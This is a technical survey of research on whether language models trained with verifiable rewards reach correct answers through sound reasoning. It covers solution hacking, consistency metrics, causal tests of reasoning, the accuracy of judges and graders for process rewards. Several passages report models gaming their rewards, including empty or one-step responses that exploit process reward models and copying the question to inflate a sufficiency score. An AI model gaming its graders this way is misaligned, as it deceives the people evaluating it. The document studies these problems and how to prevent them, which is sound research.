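In 2025, Mang and colleagues tested four leading models on 32 problems that their small model had sometimes answered correctly but never with sound reasoning. Human annotators checked one response from each model to each problem. They found faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because of how the problems were chosen, the results show that much stronger models could make the same kinds of error, but not how often they did so on ordinary problems. o4-mini also tended to leave out steps, which may have raised its rate.

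Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested newer models with a different check. They looked for what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the correct answer through a shortcut, such as a numerical search, a guessed formula or a remembered answer, instead of the step that the problem is supposed to test. Such a solution can contain no false statements. In one example, a model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulfate and confirms that it fits, but never rules out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

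A solution can fail this check and still be sound. In the paper's main mathematical example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tests nearby numbers until it finds six primes with the right product. The paper counts this as a hack because the model searches for the answer instead of deriving it as intended. But every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so if the six numbers are prime, the matching product proves the answer.

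To apply the check at scale, the researchers had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions and used some of the labels to tune a panel of three language models. The panel decides by majority vote, and no model votes on its own solutions. It agreed with the experts 75% of the time, missing 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, the researchers treat the hacking rates they report as lower bounds. This is plausible for the models as a group but less certain for a model that rarely hacks, since most of its solutions are clean and can only produce false alarms.

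The panel graded 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged as hacks |
|--|--|--|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
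| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Shortcuts were much rarer on easy problems. For the strongest version in each model family, the panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 16.1% of those to competition problems and 26.3% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. But difficulty is not the only factor. On PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, the rate across models was only 16%, possibly because its answers are harder to guess and check.

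In a further experiment, the researchers told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and clean fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, which the models rarely replaced with proper derivations.

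The results also depend on the task. *Not What You Meant* (2026) compared models' reasoning on logic problems with verdicts from a solver. It found no contradictions for three frontier models among correct answers whose reasoning contained a checkable verdict. Among weaker models, the required reasoning on one set of questions supported only 1 of 23 correct answers from a Qwen model and none of 25 from Llama 3.

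Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages shortcuts because a guess might earn the reward, while giving up never does. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that about 43% of its flagged solutions were correct, compared with 42% of the rest. If the rates were also this close within each problem, an outcome reward would barely favour proper derivations.

The researchers have not tested the conjecture in a controlled training experiment, and newer models do not consistently take more shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the percentage of all solutions that were flagged fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Successive versions can differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so these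 trends cannot show whether reinforcement learning causes the shortcuts.

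## Measuring unsupported answers before and during training

The simplest measurements compare the final answer with the conclusion of the reasoning. Stricter ones check every step, and causal tests rerun the model on altered reasoning. To compare them, suppose that a model writes eight rollouts for the door problem, whose correct answer is 20:

| Rollouts | Reasoning concludes | Final answer | All steps valid? |
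|--|--|--|--|
| A, B | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| C, D | 20 | 20 | No |
| E | 11 | 20 | No |
| F, G | 11 | 11 | No |
| H | 20 | 10 | Yes |

C and D calculate 11 and then jump to 20 within the reasoning. H reasons correctly but gives the wrong final answer. Five of the eight final answers are correct, so ordinary accuracy is 62.5%.

### Agreement between reasoning and answer

Let cᵢ be 1 if the final answer of rollout i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be 1 if that answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning. In the AutoRubric paper, Jia and colleagues define strict accuracy as the share of rollouts that meet both conditions:

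$$\text{StrictAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i s_i = \text{Acc} - \text{CBIR}$$

CBIR, the correct-but-inconsistent rate, is the share of all rollouts whose answer is correct but contradicts the reasoning. In the example, only E is correct but inconsistent, so CBIR is 12.5% and strict accuracy is 62.5% − 12.5% = 50%. The overall inconsistency rate is 25% because it also includes H. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia and colleagues call strict accuracy "reliability-conditioned accuracy".

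CBIR can rise simply because more answers are correct, so the share of correct answers that are inconsistent is also worth reporting. Here that share is one in five.

*Prioritizing the Best* splits the judge's work into four steps:

1. Extract the conclusion that the reasoning implies.
2. Extract the final answer and put it in a standard form. If the question lists the options, replace an option letter with the content of that option.
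3. Compare the two, ignoring missing units and differences in number format.
4. Abstain if the response has no valid final answer. An abstention does not count as an inconsistency.

For E, the judge extracts 11 and 20 and reports a mismatch. The first step is harder when the reasoning switches from one value to another. One response in the AutoRubric paper solves 2z − 15 = 7, gets z = 11, finds that no option matches, and then asserts that z is 12, which is option C. The last value in the reasoning agrees with the answer, but the judge took 11 as the conclusion and marked the response inconsistent. A judge that applied the same standard to C and D would flag them too, and strict accuracy would fall to 25%.

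Jia and colleagues inspected verdicts by hand and found two recurring sources of error. One was late revisions like these, and the other was questions whose options appear only in the image. A text-only judge cannot match "the blue triangle" to option "B".

These choices can change the result substantially. Both papers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training and report the same accuracy on each of five benchmarks. Yet the average CBIR is 3.8% in the AutoRubric paper and 1.7% in the later one, probably because the judging procedures differ. Values from different judges are therefore not comparable, even under the same formula.

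### Valid steps

C and D count as successes under strict accuracy, although their steps do not lead to 20. To exclude them, a judge has to check the steps. Suppose that C of the G rollouts for a problem have a correct answer, and that D of them also have valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues use these counts to estimate the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds:

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

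The first formula requires only a correct answer, while the second also requires valid reasoning. In the example, G is 8, C is 5 and D is 2, so Pass@2 is 1 − 3/28, or 89%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 46%. Mang and colleagues use a similar measure, Verified Pass@N. Their outcome-trained model scored 26.7% on it at 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024, 31 percentage points below its standard Pass@N.

Two simpler ratios are more useful for tracking a training run. D/C is the share of correct answers with valid reasoning, 40% here. D/G is the share of all rollouts with both a correct answer and valid reasoning, 25% here. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the second ratio the Faithful Reasoning Rate, where "faithful" means sound.

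They also had each step judged in about 1,000 solutions written by Qwen3-8B. Of the 388 solutions with a correct answer, half (194) contained at least one wrong step, although only 18% of the steps in all 388 were wrong. Another 18 solutions, like H, had a wrong answer but no step marked wrong.

A requirement that every step be correct is harder to meet as solutions get longer. These solutions had about five steps each. If every step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 95% of five-step solutions would pass but only 37% of hundred-step ones. A model that learns to write longer solutions can therefore score worse without making more errors per step, and many of the extra errors may not affect the answer.

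### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Rollouts A and B pass every check so far, but the model may have settled on 20 before it wrote either of them. Yu and colleagues test for this with Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare pₖ with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

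$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose that cutting A and B at four points gives these probabilities for the answer 20:

| Rollout | First quarter | First half | First three quarters | All |
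|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence between 5% and 95% is 0.71. A therefore has a CIR of (0.71 + 0.71 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.36, while B has a CIR of 0. B's steps are valid and agree with its answer, but the model would have answered 20 without most of them.

Reasoning with a high CIR can still be unsound. F reaches 11 by invalid steps, and its answer of 11 may depend entirely on those steps. A low CIR also doesn't always indicate a fault. Once the model has derived the answer, further text adds almost nothing to the sum, so a solution that spends its second half checking the result will score lower than the same solution without the check.

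The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can recover an answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then ask a verifier model to follow the remaining text to an answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

SR is lenient. For E, the verifier would probably follow the steps to 11 both times, so SR would be 1 even though the model answered 20. If the verifier replies both times that it found no answer, the formula, taken literally, counts this as agreement, so implementations should score that case as 0.

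### What outcome-only training does to both measures

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. They used GRPO with an outcome reward, 20,000 examples per task, and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They chose tasks that the model could already solve some of the time but had room to improve on.

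CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17, while each held steady or rose on the rest. Higher accuracy therefore does not guarantee that reasoning plays a larger role, though the results do not show that outcome rewards generally weaken that role. Changes in accuracy correlated significantly with changes in SR (0.57) but not with changes in CIR (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

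At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning that cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer. On a task that applies a series of operations to a matrix, the model improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B's entire reasoning by the end of training was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

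To test whether such reasoning helped, the researchers trained separate models to answer immediately. These models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on the remaining tasks. The result on the low-scoring tasks suggests that the low scores were not just a flaw in the measures, because the model could learn those tasks at least as well without writing out any reasoning.

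The pattern depends on the task and the model. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Low scores were more common in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while SR generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter one. None of these models had previously learned to write long reasoning, so the figures may not apply to models that have.

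A task's scores before training partly predicted its scores afterward, with a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. A low initial score is therefore a reason to change the training plan, and Yu and colleagues tested two ways to do so.

### Supervised examples and direct rewards

The first remedy was a small amount of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, mostly matrix, bit-counting and logic puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step solutions, and the model learned to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answer. Ordinary outcome-only training followed, with these approximate results:

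| Example solutions | Final CIR | Final SR |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. The examples may have helped by teaching both a method for solving the task and a habit of writing down the steps.

The second remedy needs no example solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

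$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR for the reward at ten cuts instead of at every token. Weights of 1.0 worked best. With α at 1.0, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning receives the same reward as a correct answer without it. Accuracy still ended about level with outcome-only training, although it rose more slowly at first in extra runs with the CIR reward. On tasks the model could hardly solve at the start, neither reward reliably improved accuracy.

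A model can exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the verifier receives the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore also evaluated the trained models with a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

The measure that a run did not reward provides better evidence than the one it did. Training on either CIR or SR generally raised the other. GPT-4o mini was the verifier for both the SR reward and the SR evaluation, so a rise in SR after training on SR could partly reflect that verifier's biases. CIR does not use the verifier.

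### How far to trust the judge

The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with those of people. Mang and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 859 solutions with correct answers. Gemini received the problem, the correct answer and a description of the six fault types, and human annotators labeled the same solutions:

| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: faulty |
|--|--|--|
| Annotators: sound | 462 | 93 |
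| Annotators: faulty | 9 | 295 |

The paper reports an F1 score of 0.90 for its judge, Gemini, with "sound" as the positive verdict. F1 combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the judge finds). With "faulty" as the positive verdict, recall is 97% but precision is only 76%, giving an F1 of 0.85. By the annotators' standard, 93 of Gemini's 388 accusations were wrong, although the paper says Gemini makes very few spurious ones.

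Gemini flagged 45% of these solutions, while the annotators found faults in 35%. If a judge flags a share f of solutions, detects a share d of the real faults and wrongly flags a share a of sound solutions, the corrected share of faulty solutions is

$$\frac{f-a}{d-a} = \frac{0.452-0.168}{0.970-0.168} \approx 0.35$$

This correction works on new solutions only if the judge's error rates stay the same, but they may change as training changes the model's style. Labeling a fresh sample by hand from time to time addresses this.

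A judge's rare mistakes matter more when one accepted solution among many attempts counts as success. Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 faulty solutions, or 3%. Suppose a model never solves a problem with sound reasoning but writes 100 faulty solutions that reach the correct answer. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it has a 95% chance of accepting at least one. Verified Pass@1,024 can therefore overstate what a model can do, even with a judge that looks accurate on single solutions.

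A second way to test a judge is to plant errors. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correctly answered mathematics solutions by two Qwen3.5 models and made four altered copies of each:

- One copy has a different number in the middle of the reasoning but the same final answer.
- Another lacks the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the final answer.
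- A third has a wrong final answer after unchanged reasoning.
- The last has the same wrong answer wherever the correct one appeared, so that the reasoning and the answer agree.

Three judges graded every version. They accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the copies with a changed number. Removing the last quarter also made little difference. The two larger judges usually rejected wrong final answers, but accepted them more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. The smallest judge, which Wen and colleagues used, accepted most wrong answers.

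This result may not contradict Gemini's 97% detection rate, because the faults were different. One altered number in a long solution is often just a slip, and correcting it restores a valid argument. The last quarter of a long solution may only repeat a check. Mang and colleagues tested faults that the models had made themselves, many of them more serious. Still, the planted errors show that these three judges cannot reliably confirm that every step is correct.

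They also weaken the evidence from Wen and colleagues that outcome rewards increase the share of sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues defended their judge by showing that it agreed with larger ones, but two judges that both base their verdicts on the final answer will agree whether or not either has checked the steps. The gap between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for newer ones. From the metric alone, the smaller gap could mean either that newer models reason more soundly or that their errors are harder for the judge to detect.

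The judge that supplies the reward should not also provide the evaluation. Training favors any output that judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, and the same judge will then count those outputs as improvement. A model can therefore learn to pass its training judge without passing a stronger one.

Mang and colleagues came close to this problem, because Gemini produced the scores that trained their rubric-based reward model and also judged the results. Checked against their human labels, Gemini did not favor the rubric-trained model. It missed 1 of that model's 153 faults and 8 of the outcome-trained model's 152. But its false alarms hid most of the difference between the two models. The annotators found faults in 33% of the rubric-trained model's correct answers and 38% of the outcome-trained model's, while Gemini flagged 45% and 46%. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem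 in one of their AutoRubric evaluations by training with the open model gpt-oss-20b and grading reasoning quality with GPT-4o.

### What to log during a run

The first measurements belong before training, on a fixed set of problems that the run will not use. At each checkpoint, a useful log contains:

- **Agreement:** accuracy, the inconsistency rate and CBIR, separately for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia and colleagues found initial inconsistency rates of 5.9% and 1.8% for these two types, so a change in the mix alone can move the average.
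- **Validity:** the share of correct answers with valid reasoning, according to a judge that plays no part in the reward, together with that judge's error rates on a hand-labeled sample.
- **Causal role:** CIR at ten cuts and SR, on a subset if cost is a concern.
- **Length and missing verdicts:** the length of the reasoning, the share of responses that hit the token limit, and the share of judgments that end without a verdict.

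Missing verdicts can be mistaken for bad reasoning. Under Taşaltı and colleagues' majority rule, a solution can fail because the judge ran out of tokens, even if no judgment rejected it. They recalculated the score with unfinished judgments counted as approvals, which shows how much of the gap the judge's token limit could explain. The model's token limit can matter even more. Raising it changed Pass@64 by more than 50 points in one of their tests, while the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at zero.

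The sample has to be large enough to detect the expected change. If the true CBIR is 6%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 500 responses and 2.4 points with 100. A rise from 2% to 6% would be clear with 500 responses but could easily be noise with 100.

Large samples take a lot of compute, but not every checkpoint needs one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) used 32 responses per problem at all 13 checkpoints of a small model and 256 at only five of them. Pass@32 appeared to fall during training, but Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The scoring covered only the correctness of final answers, but the same schedule would suit measures that need a judge.

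Rollouts from the training problems are worth logging separately because they show what the reward is reinforcing. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia and colleagues inspected 500 rollouts per checkpoint in two runs that started from the same model. In the run on text-only arithmetic, the judge flagged at most 0.4% as inconsistent. In the run on problems with images, it flagged between 6.2% and 10.8%, and up to 5.6% of the rollouts were inconsistent but still earned more than half the reward. Saving the full text of these rollouts allows them to be regraded if the first judge proves unreliable.

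## Choosing who or what grades the reasoning

A grader has to score the reasoning during training to change what a model learns. At 512 rollouts per training step, 200 training steps require more than 100,000 grades, so cost matters almost as much as accuracy. The table compares five graders on a group of eight rollouts with five steps each.

| Grader | What it needs beforehand | Work per group |
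|--|--|--|
| Process reward model | A model trained on labeled steps | 40 step scores |
| Judge with general instructions | One prompt for all problems | 8 calls |
| Judge with a problem-specific rubric | A rubric for every training problem | 8 calls |
| Judge that ranks the correct solutions | One prompt for all problems | 1 long call |
| Consistency checker | A model that can tell which answer the reasoning supports | 8 short calls |

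Scoring 40 steps may take less compute than calling a judge 8 times, because a step score can be a single token, while a judge often writes an assessment before giving its score.

### Step-level feedback before RLVR

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on answers. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. One version learned to imitate human-written solutions, and another learned only from whether its own answers were correct. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. People then checked the steps of 200 selected solutions with correct answers.

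| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|--|--|--|--|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but answer-only training left far more faulty reasoning behind the correct ones.

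Both reward models score a solution after every step. The process reward model was trained on human labels of whether the steps so far were correct, while the outcome-supervised model was trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The outcome-supervised model's predictions still agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that the result may not hold in other domains, because wrong steps in these problems rarely lead to the correct answer. Wrong steps can more easily accompany a correct answer when the question is multiple-choice or the model has memorized the answer.

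The results do not show that human step labels made a better selector. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is small, and the annotators often disagreed. The rates are 0.6% and 0.5% when counting only errors that both annotators marked, and 8.3% and 6.5% when counting errors that either one marked. The labels were also expensive. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data for disagreement or ambiguity, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

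Lightman and colleagues scaled up the approach in 2023 with PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels for individual reasoning steps. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of problems from the MATH test set. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) says that these process reward models consistently outperform outcome-supervised ones on reasoning tasks, and that annotation cost is the bottleneck.

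Later work therefore automated the labeling. In Monte Carlo estimation, for example, a model completes a partial solution many times, and the latest step is labeled by how often the completions reach the correct answer. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, apply a similar idea without training a scorer. They cut the reasoning at several points, sample several answers from each point, and reward each step by the change in accuracy. A step that raises accuracy from 25% to 75% receives a reward of 0.5.

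Their aim was to shorten reasoning, and they succeeded without losing accuracy. But the method has a serious weakness as a test of soundness, because it measures whether a step helps the model reach the answer, not whether the step is valid. In the faulty door solution, the unexplained jump from 11 to 20 would probably raise accuracy more than any other step and earn the largest reward.

### Why step scorers are hard to train against

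Choosing among finished solutions puts little optimization pressure on a scorer. Uesato and colleagues also trained on a process reward model's choices, but for at most five rounds. In each round, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and learned to imitate the resulting solutions. Large-scale reinforcement learning gives a policy much longer to find responses that the scorer overrates.

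The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that helped popularize RLVR, tried process reward models early on and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned step scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking and that retraining it complicates the whole process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's technical report, shows such hacking with a different learned scorer, a helpfulness reward model whose score rose during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

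*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a policy can learn to exploit a process reward model that supplies its reward. With a reward model trained on step labels, the policy produced empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. With one trained without labels, hacking began much later, but the policy eventually wrote a single step and stopped. In another run, it put the entire solution into one long step.

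Averaging the step scores, a common choice, would encourage short responses because the average does not penalize missing steps. A rollout of one true statement scores 1.0, while a complete solution with nine valid steps and one invalid step scores 0.9.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses cheaper labels, which mark only whether a solution's answer is correct. It trains a verifier to reason about the solution and predict the label, and rewards only the prediction. The verifier also gets better at checking steps, much as the outcome-supervised model did in 2022. But if the verifier stays fixed while a policy trains against it, the policy can still learn to exploit its mistakes.

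The risk remains when a judge replaces the step scorer. In *PAPO* (2026), a policy trained only on a rubric-based score for its reasoning first wrote longer responses, and then its accuracy collapsed. Multiplying that score by the outcome reward, so that wrong answers scored zero, prevented the collapse. It is therefore safer to use a reasoning grade alongside the outcome reward than in place of it.

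### Finding faulty reasoning behind correct answers

A judge with general instructions needs no step labels, but it must be able to follow the mathematics. Ding and colleagues tested several models on solutions that had correct answers but sometimes contained an invalid step. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a 72-billion-parameter process reward model found most of the faulty solutions, but also flagged many sound ones, often for trivial flaws such as an unsimplified fraction. Stronger judges were more accurate but too slow to use during training.

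The researchers therefore trained a small judge. Qwen3-32B marked the first error in a large set of solutions with correct answers, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to find it by reinforcement learning. The small judge earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly called a solution faulty, it lost part of the reward for naming the wrong step:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|\hat{t}-t|}{n}$$

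Here t is the step with the first error, t̂ is the judge's guess, and n is the number of steps. If the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 4, a judge that names step 6 earns 0.8. A judge that guesses the solution is faulty without locating the error therefore earns less than one that finds it. The trained judge detected faulty solutions much better than the model it started from, though its training labels include any mistakes Qwen3-32B made.

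A rubric makes the task easier in another way, by telling the judge what a sound solution to this particular problem has to establish. Mang and colleagues compared three ways of detecting faulty reasoning behind correct answers:

| Grader | What guides it | F1 |
|--|--|--|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model | Its training on steps | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted as a verifier | A description of the six fault types | 0.55 |
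| A 4-billion-parameter rubric reward model | A rubric for the problem | 0.69 |

The rubric reward model scores each solution from 0 to 10, which gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Of the solutions that scored 0, 98.2% were faulty, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and also produced the scores used to train the rubric reward model, whereas the verifier received only a prompt. Mang and colleagues also chose the cutoffs for the two scoring models to maximize detection performance, which they could not do for the yes-or-no verifier. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of rubrics from Gemini's ability. The AutoRubric experiments compare rubrics with a plain judge more directly.

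Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini as a direct scorer because of the cost. They estimate that their method needs one Gemini call per problem, while direct scoring would need about 200 for ten solutions of twenty steps each. This overstates the saving, because Gemini also had to grade many solutions to produce the training scores, and a direct judge could grade each whole solution in one call, for a total of ten. The larger saving comes during reinforcement learning, when the small model does all the grading.

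Like a process reward model, this scorer stays fixed while the policy changes, so it may score valid solutions too low when they differ from those in its training data. A rubric at least lets a person see which criterion a solution failed and correct that criterion if it is wrong.

### Training with different graders

Good detection does not guarantee good training. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times on the same problems. One run used only the outcome reward, and each of the others added a different reasoning grade with equal weight. These are the averages over five benchmarks of problems with images:

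| Reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|--|--|--|--|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Outcome only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Outcome and process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Outcome and general judge | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| Outcome and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Training with the process reward model kept contradictions fairly rare but barely changed accuracy, so strict accuracy ended about the same as with outcome-only training. Jia and colleagues found that the process reward model helped early in training but later stopped helping, which they attribute to the policy's responses drifting away from the reward model's training data.

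The graders in these runs differed in size and input as well as type. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters and had access to the images, while the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was larger and received only text. A stronger step scorer might have done better.

The general judge used the same scale for every problem, from 1.0 for a clear and sound derivation to 0.0 for missing or nonsensical reasoning. Its prompt listed qualities such as logical coherence and correct calculation, but no criteria specific to the problem. The paper calls this scale a rubric but does not test problem-specific rubrics, so it cannot show whether they would have beaten ranking.

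For the ranking reward, the same judge model reads all the correct solutions to a problem together and ranks them, allowing ties. A solution gets a larger reward if it beats more of the others, and wrong answers get nothing extra. Ranking beat the general judge on four of the five benchmarks. Its overall lead of 2.4 percentage points is suggestive but not conclusive, since the paper reports one run per method and each average has a standard error of about one point. The method of converting ranks to rewards made little difference, with four versions producing strict accuracies between 53.2% and 54.7%, all above the general judge's.

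The benefit of ranking depended on the type of question. On multiple-choice questions, ranking raised accuracy from 55.8% under outcome-only training to 58.7%. On open-ended questions, accuracy was 44.7% either way, but the share of inconsistent responses fell from 14.7% to 2.8%. None of these figures measures how many of the steps were valid.

Jia and colleagues argue that ranking also gives a steadier reward. They took eight rollouts for each of 500 problems and graded each rollout four times. The variance of a rollout's reward across the four gradings averaged 0.026 with the general judge and 0.016 with ranking. Part of this reduction may come from wrong rollouts, which always receive a ranking reward of 0. Their rewards have no variance, so they lower the average regardless of how consistent the judge is.

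Ranking the correct solutions in a group provides no signal when there is only one or when they all tie. If they all rely on the same unsound shortcut and tie, only the outcome reward remains. Scoring solutions individually can have the same limitation under GRPO. If every correct solution receives 0.5 because its reasoning is faulty and every wrong one receives 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

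### Rewarding consistency alone

Lin and colleagues tried a simpler signal in CLARITY. A small language model reads the reasoning and lists the options presented there as correct. The policy loses reward if the list differs from the policy's final answer, or if the reasoning contains no clear verdict on the options. The checker needs no legal or medical knowledge, because it only has to recognize statements such as "option B is invalid".

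Training has two stages. In the first, on 500 questions, the policy earns reward for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is correct. The second stage drops this requirement and rewards both consistency and a correct answer. The full method also breaks easy questions into separate statements and recombines them into harder ones. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on legal and medical examination questions:

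| Training | Accuracy | Consistent | Correct and consistent |
|--|--|--|--|
| None | 39.4% | 90.5% | 35.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| Two-stage consistency training | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Recombined questions only | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Both | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

Recombining the questions contributed almost as much as consistency training, although the paper's title credits "reasoning consistency alone". Without recombined questions, consistency training raised the share of correct and consistent responses by 4.6 percentage points over outcome-only training but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. On the medical questions, consistency training alone raised that share by only 1.9 points, while recombined questions alone raised it by 4.6.

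The full method also did better when the researchers reformatted the test questions by asking about each option separately or regrouping the options. On these versions, 52.0% of its responses were both correct and consistent, compared with 45.5% after two-stage consistency training alone and 39.3% after outcome-only training.

The researchers also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the checker, as a general judge that rewarded only responses without any error. They call this a process reward model, although it was only prompted and had no training on steps. With this judge, 51.1% of responses were both correct and consistent, no better than with the outcome reward alone. A 7-billion-parameter model could apparently check whether legal reasoning matched an answer, but not whether the reasoning was right.

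Even this simple check requires a reasonably capable model. The 7-billion-parameter checker detected 94% of the inconsistencies labeled by DeepSeek-V3, while models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters detected 40% and 21%. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker led to simpler, more superficial reasoning that a weak checker could easily parse. Leaving out the first stage had a similar effect even with the larger checker. Responses became much shorter and more often gave a general verdict without analyzing the options.

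Consistent reasoning can still be wrong. Legal and medical experts rated 50 responses per domain on a five-point scale, and the full method raised the average correctness score only from 3.3 to 3.5. Training was moderately slower, at about 3.5 minutes per step instead of 2.

### Which grader to use

No study described here compares all five graders on the same model, so the choice of grader should start from the faults found in a sample of the policy's own rollouts.

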